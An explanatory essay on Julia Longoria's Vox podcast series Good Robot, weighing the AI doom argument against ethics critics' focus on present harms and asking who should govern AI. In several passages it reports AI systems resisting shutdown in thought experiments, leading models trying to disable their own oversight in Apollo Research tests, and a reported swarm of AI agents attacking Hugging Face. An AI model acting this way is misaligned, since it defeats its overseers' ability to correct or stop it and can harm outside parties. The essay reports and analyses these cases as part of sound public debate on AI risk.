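# Julia Longoria's conclusions from Good Robot: AI risk and whom to trust

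## What was Good Robot, and what did Longoria think at the start?

*Good Robot* is a four-part audio series about artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who build it, fund it and argue about it. The news site Vox released it in March 2025 on *Unexplainable*, its podcast about open questions in science. The podcast's staff made the series with Future Perfect, a Vox section that covers neglected issues that might matter a great deal. Much of the series concerns the AI doom argument, which is that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task) would escape human control if engineers built it with present methods, and could kill everyone. Others in the series think this worry distracts from the damage AI already does.

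The host, Julia Longoria, is an audio journalist who started in local public radio, at WLRN in Miami and WNYC in New York. She then hosted *The Experiment* for The Atlantic and, according to WNYC, became host and managing editor of *More Perfect*, a show about the US Supreme Court. She was new to Vox, which said in its launch announcement of 5 March that she would become a permanent co-host of *Unexplainable* (Vox, 2025).

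### The four episodes

Episodes came out on Wednesdays and Saturdays over two weeks, and each was between 50 and 58 minutes long. Vox advertised every episode with at least one question.

| Released | Title | What the episode asks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | The magic intelligence in the sky | Why do so many billionaires and technology leaders worry about paper clips? |
| 15 March 2025 | Everything is not awesome | Who is responsible when a robot does bad things, and does anyone take the people warning about present harm seriously? |
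| 19 March 2025 | Let's fix everything | Is building AI the way to do the most good in the world? |
| 22 March 2025 | Who, me? | What can people do as robots multiply, how can they take control, and can they do so at all? |

The paperclips come from a thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. "The magic intelligence in the sky" is Sam Altman's phrase for superintelligence. Altman heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

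In its 5 March announcement, Vox promised to examine both the hype and the "potential horrors" of AI. Longoria would trace the rise of the technology and the ideologies of the people making it, so that listeners could understand what it means for their own lives and for humanity. Vox was promising to explain what people believe, without committing to judge who is right. In its one-line description of the trailer, *Introducing: Good Robot*, Vox says only that this is a new series about AI from *Unexplainable* and Future Perfect.

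Those are Vox's words. Longoria gave her own reasons for taking up the subject in the first episode, which TED reran as *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). One was her impression that "scientists in the know can't even agree" on what people should worry about.

### Rationalists, ethics critics and effective altruists

The rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, spread the AI doom argument. They try to reason better than people usually do, about anything from monetary policy to dating, and they rely heavily on thought experiments. Many are programmers. Kelsey Piper, a Future Perfect writer who has read Yudkowsky since she was 15, told Longoria that rationalists think the human brain has bugs that a person can learn about and correct for. Piper found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's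 serial in which Harry has kind guardians who teach him science. Yudkowsky openly wrote it to bring readers to the site.

According to the first episode, Yudkowsky was 17 in 1996 when he wrote that humanity could end dictatorships, world hunger and even death. At the time, he thought a superintelligence was the way to do it. At around 20, while researching how to build one, he became convinced that the attempt would almost certainly go badly. Piper summarized his position as two claims. The first is that people can build an AI smarter than humans, possibly soon, and that it will change the world. The second is that getting it right is extraordinarily difficult, so things will probably go wrong.

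Many people accepted the claim about power without the warning attached to it. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring OpenAI, a company that Yudkowsky believes is on track to cause a catastrophe. Longoria says Altman and his co-founder Elon Musk "missed the part" about not building superintelligence yet. That seems a bit too simple, at least for Musk, who appears to have heard the warning and drawn the opposite practical lesson from it. He had publicly described AI as potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he said he co-founded OpenAI because he wanted AI to arrive "in a good way."

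Ethics critics hold that AI's present harms, such as discrimination, deserve attention before hypothetical catastrophes. Longoria uses their more common name, AI ethicists, and introduces them at the end of the first episode as technologists who adopted none of Yudkowsky's claims. The second episode covers them.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways to do the most good. The drowning child in Vox's description of the third episode comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who asked readers to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost anyone would agree that they should wade in, even if it ruined their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a person who can save a child abroad with a similar sacrifice should do that too. Some effective altruists extend this reasoning to people who do not exist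 yet, and apply it to AI. If a superintelligence could end humanity, preventing that might do more good than any ordinary charity. The same reasoning might also favour building a superintelligence, if a well-made one could cure diseases and end poverty.

Future Perfect was familiar with AI risk and the people worried about it well before *Good Robot*. An earlier episode of its podcast, on the same Vox feed as the trailer, followed Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who wants the world to take threats to the distant future seriously, including AI. The episode notes refer listeners to a talk on AI that Tallinn gave at an effective altruism conference. Piper had moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and lived with people she met through LessWrong. Longoria was the outsider on the project, and one of her first guides to the AI doom argument was a colleague who had found it convincing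 as a teenager.

### "Above my pay grade"

Longoria calls herself a "normie", by which she means someone outside the AI world. In the first episode, she says she had avoided thinking about AI, with only a sense that "the vibes are kind of bad over there". She still heard warnings from Musk and the United Nations, and they were unlike anything she remembered hearing about earlier inventions. Nobody had talked about a cell phone apocalypse. The Y2K scare came closest, and even that "wasn't going to wipe out humanity". But she would also hear others dismiss existential risk as an enormous distraction. "It all feels way above my pay grade," she says, and describes plugging her ears.

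At the start, Longoria thought she could not judge AI risk because she was no AI scientist and "couldn't tell you the first thing about how to build a good robot". She also thought her judgement would make no difference, because she was "just along for the ride of whatever technologists decide to make". Somebody could give up either belief and keep the other, so any account of how Longoria changed has to track them separately. A reporter might learn enough to form a view of the AI doom argument and still feel powerless, or might stay unsure about the science and still demand a say.

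Longoria says that despite the hype around ChatGPT, she had only recently learned that it is a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model picks up patterns in the text and uses probabilities to generate language. For example, it will most likely continue "On Monday I went to the grocery" with "store". As Longoria explains it, OpenAI's big advance came less from intricate code than from scale: more money, more computing power and training data amounting to nearly the whole internet. As a result, nobody could point to a line of code that explained why the model had improved.

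Longoria had more trouble with the word "superintelligence". After explaining how Yudkowsky's ideas reached OpenAI, she says she still isn't clear on what it means, and that it has "some religious vibes to it".

Longoria started looking into AI because of her job. She had recently gone to work with Vox, which by her account had covered AI more or less from the start, and whose parent company, Vox Media, had become a partner of OpenAI. In an episode released in March 2025, she says that Vox Media announced the partnership the year before and that she is "not totally sure what it means". She doesn't say what OpenAI pays, if anything, or how long the partnership runs. Later she says that because of the partnership, OpenAI is likely training its model on the podcast, including the words she is speaking.

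Listeners had good reason to want that disclosure, because OpenAI is a central subject of the series and a journalist whose employer is its partner could be tempted to go easy on it. The first episode does not sound as if Longoria did. She gives airtime to Yudkowsky's view that the company is heading for catastrophe, and she is openly uneasy about its use of her work. But she treats the deal mainly as something that happened to her, one more decision made by other people. She does not discuss whether Vox Media has come to depend on OpenAI's money.

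### What she thought by the end of the first episode

Longoria opens the series by asking how some people came to believe in an AI apocalypse, and then asks, "Should I be afraid?" Most of the episode covers the history of that belief. She answers the question about her own fear only in the last few minutes, and tentatively. After talking to Yudkowsky, Piper and many other rationalists, she still found it hard to imagine that ChatGPT, or the Google AI that once advised someone to use glue to stick cheese on pizza, could become catastrophic. She could understand why "building something big that you don't understand" would scare people. Still, she says, "I'm not kept up at night about a hypothetical apocalypse." She had more immediate questions, such as what OpenAI was doing with her voice "right now", and whether anyone could do something about AI problems less severe than annihilation.

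So Longoria was already leaning towards a focus on present harms before the episode on the ethics critics. If she sides with them later, that would be a smaller change of view than her opening picture of someone with her fingers in her ears suggests.

That account is also a recollection, so I treat it with some care. Longoria had attended Less Online, the rationalists' gathering in the Bay Area, the summer before the series came out, and according to Vox (2025) she spent a year working on the subject. By the time listeners heard her say that she had been avoiding AI, she had been working on it for months. She was writing for people who knew as little as she once had, and a baffled host is useful to such listeners. I see no reason to doubt that she was baffled, though the storytelling probably influenced how she described it.

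The finale came out on 22 March. Longoria's description of her avoidance, the disclosure about OpenAI and her doubts about superintelligence come from an episode released ten days earlier, which TED reran in April. Vox's launch announcement came a week before that episode. Publicity for her two later interviews followed the finale and framed the puzzle slightly differently. For *The Gray Area*, an interview show, Vox wrote on 7 April of technologists who praise AI's benefits while warning that it might destroy humanity, which places the contradiction within individuals. TED described *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria* (2025), published on 18 April, as a conversation about an ideological divide within the AI community. This is closer to what bothered Longoria in the first episode, where the experts could not agree with one another.

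## What did Longoria conclude about AI doom and about the ethics critics?

Longoria first heard the AI doom argument as a story about paperclips, and she opens the series by telling it. At Less Online, people told her that the story had helped convince them. The AI's task in the story is deliberately ridiculous, and nobody she spoke to was worried about paperclips in particular.

### The paperclip maximizer

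In the first episode, which TED reran, Longoria tells a version of the story in which somebody builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The goal never changes, and no number of paperclips is ever enough. The AI is capable enough to work out how to make paperclips from anything in the world and to anticipate people's attempts to stop it. When someone tries to switch it off, it fights back, since it can't make paperclips while it is off, and it wins because it is far cleverer than they are. Everyone in the galaxy ends up either destroyed or turned into paperclips.

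Rationalists mean this as a story about a capable machine that doesn't care about human values, not a stupid one that misunderstands its orders. As one speaker explains in the episode, the AI would understand love perfectly well and simply not care about it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry draws the general lesson that a machine can be very good at reaching goals without sharing any human values. It concludes that an AI nobody has made benevolent would be almost as dangerous as one designed to do harm.

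The off switch matters because most people's first answer to the worry is to turn the machine off. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy said he used to respond by imagining a robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. Even if nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, it would have a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Energy and knowledge are also useful for nearly any goal, and Leahy thinks a very intelligent system will by default disempower whoever is in its way.

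The story assumes much of what a doubter would want to dispute. In it, somebody gives the AI a single goal with no limit, and the AI is already unbeatable by the time anyone objects. Engineers built ChatGPT by training it on text and then adjusting its behaviour with more training, not by typing in a goal, so the realistic worry is that training produces a goal nobody chose.

Longoria found a better illustration of that worry outside the rationalist community, from the writer Brian Christian. She calls it the best AI metaphor she came across "for my brain". A little girl sweeps a dirty floor and her father praises her, so she tips the dirt back onto the floor and sweeps it up again for more praise. He wanted a clean floor, but she had learned that sweeping earns compliments. Longoria comments that it is hard to get the goals right when teaching a child to be good, and harder with a robot.

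Longoria tried the comparison on Kelsey Piper, who had her seven-month-old on her lap. Piper saw serious similarities, and said she struggles with steering something that could go extremely badly and that she can't perfectly control, and wouldn't even want to. The metaphor is good, but it covers only the first part of the paperclip story. The girl has picked up the wrong goal, but she can't lock her father out of the house. Someone can accept everything Christian describes and still doubt that it will kill anyone.

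### Piper's version without thought experiments

Longoria got the two claims about AI's power and the difficulty of getting it right by asking Piper to explain Yudkowsky's position without thought experiments.

Piper also explained why the order of Yudkowsky's claims caused so much trouble. Around 2010, most people who thought about AI assumed it might be a century away. The software they knew was Clippy, Microsoft's annoying animated paperclip. Yudkowsky had to persuade people that superintelligence was possible before he could persuade them to hold off building it. Anyone who accepted the first claim but ignored the second had a strong reason to invest in AI. Piper thinks this was fairly predictable, and it makes her sad. When Longoria asked Yudkowsky whether he felt gratified that his ideas had gone mainstream, he said he had wanted things not to go terribly, and they were going terribly.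 Some of the people at the conference worked for OpenAI and similar companies.

The claim about difficulty has some support that doesn't rely on paperclips. According to Piper, Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence was most likely to be safe if people understood it from the ground up, so that they knew why it made each decision. Large language models are the opposite, since even their makers can't say exactly why the models improved.

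That is a good reason not to trust such a system with much power, but it falls well short of showing that the system would kill everyone, which is what Yudkowsky told Longoria would happen if anyone built a superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Piper said, more mildly, that things are likely to go wrong. Other rationalists gave Longoria their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to humanity not surviving. One said over 50 percent and another around 80 or 90. Longoria had read that Yudkowsky's was above 95, though she had also seen him tweet that the number was beside the point. Listeners can learn from these figures how worried the rationalists are, but can't use them to decide whether to agree, because nobody in the episode explains how to calculate one.

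### Asking how it would happen

At the conference, Longoria tried to get past the hypotheticals by asking how AI doom could actually happen. One rationalist replied that it is really hard to say how it will happen, if it does, and a little easier to suggest ways it might. Whenever she pressed, she says, she got another series of thought experiments. One compared it to a 21st-century army defeating an 11th-century one.

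Longoria guesses that this "might be the only way" to describe a threat from a technology still early in its development.

The rationalists have a stronger defence than that. People can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing how it will happen. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which move will do it, because predicting the grandmaster's moves would take a grandmaster's skill. The army comparison works the same way. An 11th-century commander could not have described an air strike, but that would not have made his army any safer from one.

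But the beginner knows before the game starts that the other player is much better and is trying to win. The commander in the comparison likewise faces an enemy who has a thousand years' advantage and has come to fight. With AI, those points are in dispute. So the reply answers Longoria's objection as she put it, but it doesn't answer a better one: what reason is there to think that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, and will resist correction? Researchers can test for this in the systems they already have, without predicting the future in detail.

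They had begun to do so before the series came out. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that several leading models sometimes tried to disable their own oversight in artificial test scenarios. Longoria did her conference interviews the summer before, so the rationalists she met could not have mentioned it. By March 2025, though, "infancy" was a slightly generous explanation for the lack of anything concrete.

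*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026) reports the two journalists' view that warnings of catastrophe from AI lab employees deserve to be taken seriously. Their examples include a rogue swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of the claim by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

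Although none of this amounts to a route to extinction, it makes the AI doom argument harder to dismiss as a set of stories, because limited capability is the one protection that AI companies are working to remove.

### What the ethics critics say is already happening

The first episode ends with a few critics who think the whole conversation is about the wrong thing. One calls Yudkowsky's ideas "word salad". Another worries about AI killing people, but thinks about the ways it could "kill us slowly". Longoria promises to hear them out in the second episode, which Vox said would ask who is responsible when a robot does bad things.

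Face-analysis software gave the ethics critics one of their best-documented cases. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. The programs classified faces and did not match them to names, so the study doesn't measure how often the police would arrest the wrong person. The journalist Julia Angwin, introducing an interview with Gebru, describes it more loosely as showing that facial recognition often fails to identify women of colour. The study does show, through measurement rather than a thought experiment, that companies were selling products that worked far worse for some people than for others.

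Other harms come from software far less capable than a superintelligence. The sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that people use the term AI for the automated systems that help decide whether someone gets social services, as well as for chatbots and the TikTok feed. A fairly crude program that helps make those decisions can do serious damage because an agency acts on its output.

Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In March 2023, the four responded in a statement to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They blamed the harms of automated systems on the people and companies that deploy them, and argued that regulators should make those companies open and accountable.

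It is a useful correction to the paperclip story, in which whoever gave the AI its job appears only in the first line and the machine does everything else. It applies less to Yudkowsky himself, who also blames the people building AI and wants them to stop.

### Bender's octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) sets out a thought experiment that points the opposite way from the paperclips. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything they write about, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

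The octopus handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends B the instructions, the octopus can plausibly reply with something like "cool idea", because it has seen B greet other news that way. It could not build a catapult, and it doesn't know what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has no earlier exchange to imitate, so it can't help A.

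Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker uses them to convey, which is usually about something outside language. Bender made the same point in the Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, where she described a language model as a system for modelling how word forms are distributed in text. She and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, the 2019 model whose feeble perfume advertisement Longoria reads in the first episode, and its answers would not have saved the sender.

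Language models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about hard logic problems, so language models plainly do more than repeat familiar replies. Bender and Koller can fairly answer that they were writing about systems trained only on text, while engineers now also train models on images and on problems with checkable answers.

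That may rescue the claim about meaning, but it offers little reassurance about danger. An octopus that could design A's weapon would be a serious concern whether or not it knew what a bear is, and the one in the story has already cut the cable and impersonated someone. The rationalists imagine a machine that understands people completely and doesn't care about them, while Bender and Koller imagine one that understands nothing, but either machine could do harm if people gave it enough to do.

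### Is talk of extinction a distraction?

One critic in the first episode says that existential risk "makes no sense at all" and is also an enormous distraction from harms that AI is already causing. The second complaint depends heavily on the first. If the AI doom argument is nonsense, any attention it gets is wasted, but if there is even a modest chance that it's right, the ethics critics need some further reason for putting it last.

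Another critic says a thought experiment is fine as conversation, but not when it "sucks up all of the money and the resources". This objection is about budgets, many of which effective altruists fund, and it could be true even if the danger is real.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is decent evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time. It leaves open whether legislators with limited time or foundations with limited money behave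 the same way.

Each side dismisses the other's concerns. Longoria reports that when she suggests AI could take everyone's jobs, rationalists say this is nothing compared with the trouble ahead. Bender and Hanna, in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, were still complaining of "AI safety" grifters in November 2026. On an earlier episode, Hanna introduced "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid AI progress that came out just after Longoria's series, as "not real". Newton and Roose count Bender among the sceptics who think that flaws in large language models will keep them from coming close to superintelligence. So Bender disputes Yudkowsky's claim about AI's power as well as his priorities, and better evidence about funding would not settle that disagreement.

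The line between the ethics critics and the people worried about AI doom is getting harder to draw in practice. A swarm of AI agents that attacks a company involves both camps' concerns, because it does present harm and has also escaped somebody's control.

### Where Longoria comes down

In the first episode, Longoria comes closest to a verdict on AI doom when she says it doesn't keep her up at night. She is describing how she feels, and she never turns that into an estimate of the risk. Many people sleep soundly despite nuclear weapons, so her remark doesn't show that she considers the risk small.

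She accepts more of the AI doom argument than that line suggests. She grants that it is hard to teach a machine good goals and frightening to build something big that nobody understands. Those are two of the main reasons people give for Yudkowsky's claim about difficulty. But she can't picture the last step, from ChatGPT to catastrophe. She is also unsure what superintelligence is, so the fairest reading is that she leaves the argument undecided.

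Longoria agrees with the ethics critics about looking first at harms already happening. She says she has trouble getting caught up in what could happen when bad things seem to have started happening already. Her own examples, copywriters' jobs and her recorded voice, are closer to her own life than biased software is. Such harms were still a topic in her April interview, which TED's description says includes AI "pilfering" the work of authors and journalists.

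Longoria agrees with the critics about priorities, but that doesn't commit her to their charge that talk of extinction is a distraction. In the first episode she leaves that charge to them and never says that the rationalists should stop talking about extinction. She presents the two camps as rivals, which is how many of their members see themselves, but she can ask her own questions without choosing between them. She can want something done about lesser problems and still think that somebody should work on preventing annihilation.

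She took these positions in the first episode, so they don't show what she thought by the end of the series. TED's description of the April interview doesn't mention her changing her mind about either camp.

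## Whom does Longoria think we should trust, and who should decide?

Longoria can leave the AI doom argument undecided, but OpenAI and its competitors keep building in the meantime. The question of whom to trust with AI could mean whose account of the facts to believe, who has the right to decide what gets built, or what one person can do about it. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does little to answer the others. For example, an engineer can correctly explain how a model works without having any right to impose it on everyone else.

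### From the drowning child to AI

Vox introduced the third episode with Peter Singer's drowning child, a parable that "sparks a moral revolution". Lex Fridman calls Singer a key popularizer of effective altruism in his podcast's *Peter Singer* episode. Singer published the example in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), written while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. He argues that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. In his view, anyone who accepts this principle for a child drowning in a pond has also accepted it for famine.

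Getting from there to AI takes several more steps. One is to look for the ways of helping that save the most lives per dollar. Another is to count future people as much as present ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped popularize the paperclip maximizer, supposed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the Earth could support at least 10^16 more lives. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, saves an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, which is more than any ordinary charity could save.

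So far, this is a reason to prevent a catastrophe, not to build anything. Someone who wants to build AI on these grounds also has to believe that others will build it soon anyway, and that a careful builder would do better than whoever would otherwise build it first. In the first episode, which TED reran, Longoria says the people who believed in superintelligence split over this, and some set out to build it themselves to keep it safe.

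The parable is least helpful here. At the pond, the passer-by can see the child, knows how to help and risks only their own clothes. Someone who builds a superintelligence to save people puts them at risk without asking them. Singer's principle can establish that we ought to help, but it was never meant to settle who may risk other people's lives to do so.

Effective altruism faced a similar problem long before it turned to AI. In *The Drowning Child Problem*, Harris and David Edmonds, who wrote a book about Singer's thought experiment, discuss the economist Angus Deaton's criticism of foreign aid. Deaton argues that large amounts of aid can weaken the tie between a poor country's government and its citizens, because a government that relies on aid needs their taxes and consent less. The donors may mean well and have the facts right, but the people they are helping can't vote them out.

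### People who want to fix everything

The third episode is called "Let's fix everything", and Kelsey Piper uses almost the same words in the first to explain why Yudkowsky's Harry Potter appealed to her as a teenager. Harry wants to fix all the bad things in the world, and she saw no reason to stop after fixing one: "While there are any problems, I'm not done." Yudkowsky had similarly complained, in writing at 17, that 150,000 people were dying unnecessarily every day.

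Longoria tells this part of the story with some affection, but she is warier of the executives who talk about superintelligence as though it were a god. She mentions that the head of Anthropic wanted to build "machines of loving grace", and that the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Sam Altman whether he was trying to build God. Altman replied that whatever his company made would still have to obey the laws of physics. Longoria complains that nobody has made clear how a superintelligence would be smarter than people, or on what scale. Nobody can check a promise about something so vague, so there is good reason to be careful about trusting anyone who promises to save the world with a superintelligence.

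Good intentions have also been a weak form of control. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head joined OpenAI's board, partly in the hope of influencing how the company handled safety. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Two of the four directors who voted him out had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The directors had the legal authority to fire him, whether or not they were right to, but not enough power to keep him out.

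### Whose word to take

In the first episode, Longoria doesn't tell listeners which camp to believe about the facts. She says that the more she digs into the AI world, the more disagreement she finds between technologists. Because the experts disagree, listeners can't simply trust them, but that doesn't mean every expert is equally likely to be right.

The episode offers some help in telling them apart. When people at OpenAI and rival companies said they planned to build superintelligence by 2027, many people who heard this took it for the usual startup boasting. They began to take the companies more seriously after ChatGPT impressed them. This was reasonable up to a point, because ChatGPT was evidence that the companies could build powerful systems, as they had claimed, but not that they could control one.

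Longoria also reports attacks on the rationalists themselves. Some critics call them a sex cult, because many live in polyamorous communities. Bostrom once wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he has since apologized. Critics cite his remark and the rationalist community's mostly white membership to question the community's beliefs.

Criticism of the community's membership is a poor reason to think its forecasts about superintelligence are wrong, because a machine's ability to escape human control doesn't depend on who first worried about it. It is a much better reason to think these people shouldn't decide for the rest of us. If a small and unrepresentative group is choosing which risks everyone else should run, it matters a great deal who belongs to it and whom it ignores.

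The same applies to technologists who both praise AI and warn about it, like those in Vox's announcement of the *Gray Area* interview. They may be sincere about both. But even a sincere person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous has a reason to build it faster if he trusts himself more than his rivals, so he would be the wrong person to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Who gets to decide

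In the first episode, Longoria says she is "just along for the ride". She is describing who has power over AI, but she doesn't go on to say who should have it. Listeners can easily hear the remark as a demand for democratic control, and she may well have wanted them to, but someone who felt just as powerless could conclude that better experts should make the decisions.

In a clip Longoria plays, Altman is no more specific. He says "we need to think right now" about how to deploy superintelligence, share its benefits and govern it. These are the right things to think about, but he doesn't say who "we" are. If he means the people at OpenAI, the public gets whatever they decide, but if he means everyone, somebody has to set up a way for them to take part.

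In a poll that the research centre AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. That is broad agreement, but it doesn't settle which systems legislators should slow down, or how.

The main difficulty with asking ordinary people to take control of AI is that they can pay close attention and still control nothing. Someone has to test the models, read the results and have the legal power to stop a release, and most people have neither the time nor the training. A public that acts without expert help might ban something harmless and miss something dangerous. Even Yudkowsky, who by Longoria's account is annoyed that the world isn't smart enough to understand him, needs public institutions. When he called for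 a halt to large training runs in *Time* in 2023, he wanted governments to agree on it and enforce it.

But the difficulty doesn't show that experts should decide alone. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that decisions about nuclear strategy rest on moral as well as technical judgements, and that specialists have no special skill at the moral ones. Choosing how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for new medicines is also a moral judgement. An engineer can estimate the risk, but that doesn't make the engineer any better at judging whether it is worth taking.

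In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested choosing perhaps a thousand citizens by lot to study a single issue for about a year, with specialists to advise them. These citizens would have time to learn and would resemble the public far more closely than the crowd at Less Online does.

In 2023, Anthropic tried something smaller with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot's behaviour, and Anthropic trained a research model on the result. So ordinary people can contribute rules that engineers can use. But the participants weren't asked whether Anthropic should build a more powerful chatbot. Anthropic also ran the exercise voluntarily and could have ignored the results.

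Longoria doesn't answer the objection about expertise and institutions in the first episode. She has a more basic worry there, that she doesn't understand AI well enough to have an opinion. Her own work addresses part of the objection. According to TED's description of her April interview, her years of reporting on the Supreme Court helped her make complicated subjects accessible. The court is a fair comparison because nine judges make decisions that everyone else has to live with, often in language few people can follow. A reporter can explain a ruling well enough for the public to argue about it, but changing it usually takes lawyers, legislators or new judges.

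### What one person can do

Vox advertised the finale, "Who, me?", partly by asking whether people can take control at all. Longoria raised a similar question at the end of the first episode, but asking it doesn't mean she thinks they can.

The rationalists Longoria met had very personal answers. One told her that, with perhaps five or ten years left, having the best possible time was a high priority. Others weren't sure it made sense to have children. Yudkowsky had encouraged readers who wanted to save the human race to work on the problem, provided they knew the issues and didn't expect an especially high salary. These answers make sense for people who already expect a catastrophe, but they are less useful to a normie who isn't sure what to expect and has no plans to become an AI researcher.

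According to TED's description of the April interview, Longoria and the host, Sherrell Dorsey, talked about why algorithms could help ensure ethical consumption and better information. The description doesn't credit the idea to either of them, so we can't assume it is Longoria's own proposal.

The idea is reasonable. The software that recommends articles and products already ranks them by some standard, often what will keep people clicking or buying. A company could instead use a standard such as how reliable a news source is or how a manufacturer treats its workers, which would make it easier for people who care about those things to act on them. But somebody would still have to choose the standard and collect honest information about thousands of companies. If the platforms did that themselves, users would be trusting the same firms with one more decision.

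Shopping carefully also works only when people have a choice. They can switch chatbots or stop using them, but they can't pick a different system when an automated one handles their application for benefits, and nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. Longoria is in a similar position with her own voice. Her employer's parent company made the deal with OpenAI, so even if she gave up ChatGPT, OpenAI might keep training its models on her podcast.

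Authors whose books AI companies had used without permission did better by suing together. In September 2025, five months after Longoria and Dorsey discussed the "pilfering" of writers' work in an interview, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, to settle a class action over pirated books. Three writers had brought the case on behalf of the others. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful but keeping pirated copies was not, so the authors won payment for the piracy but no general right to refuse the use of their books for training.
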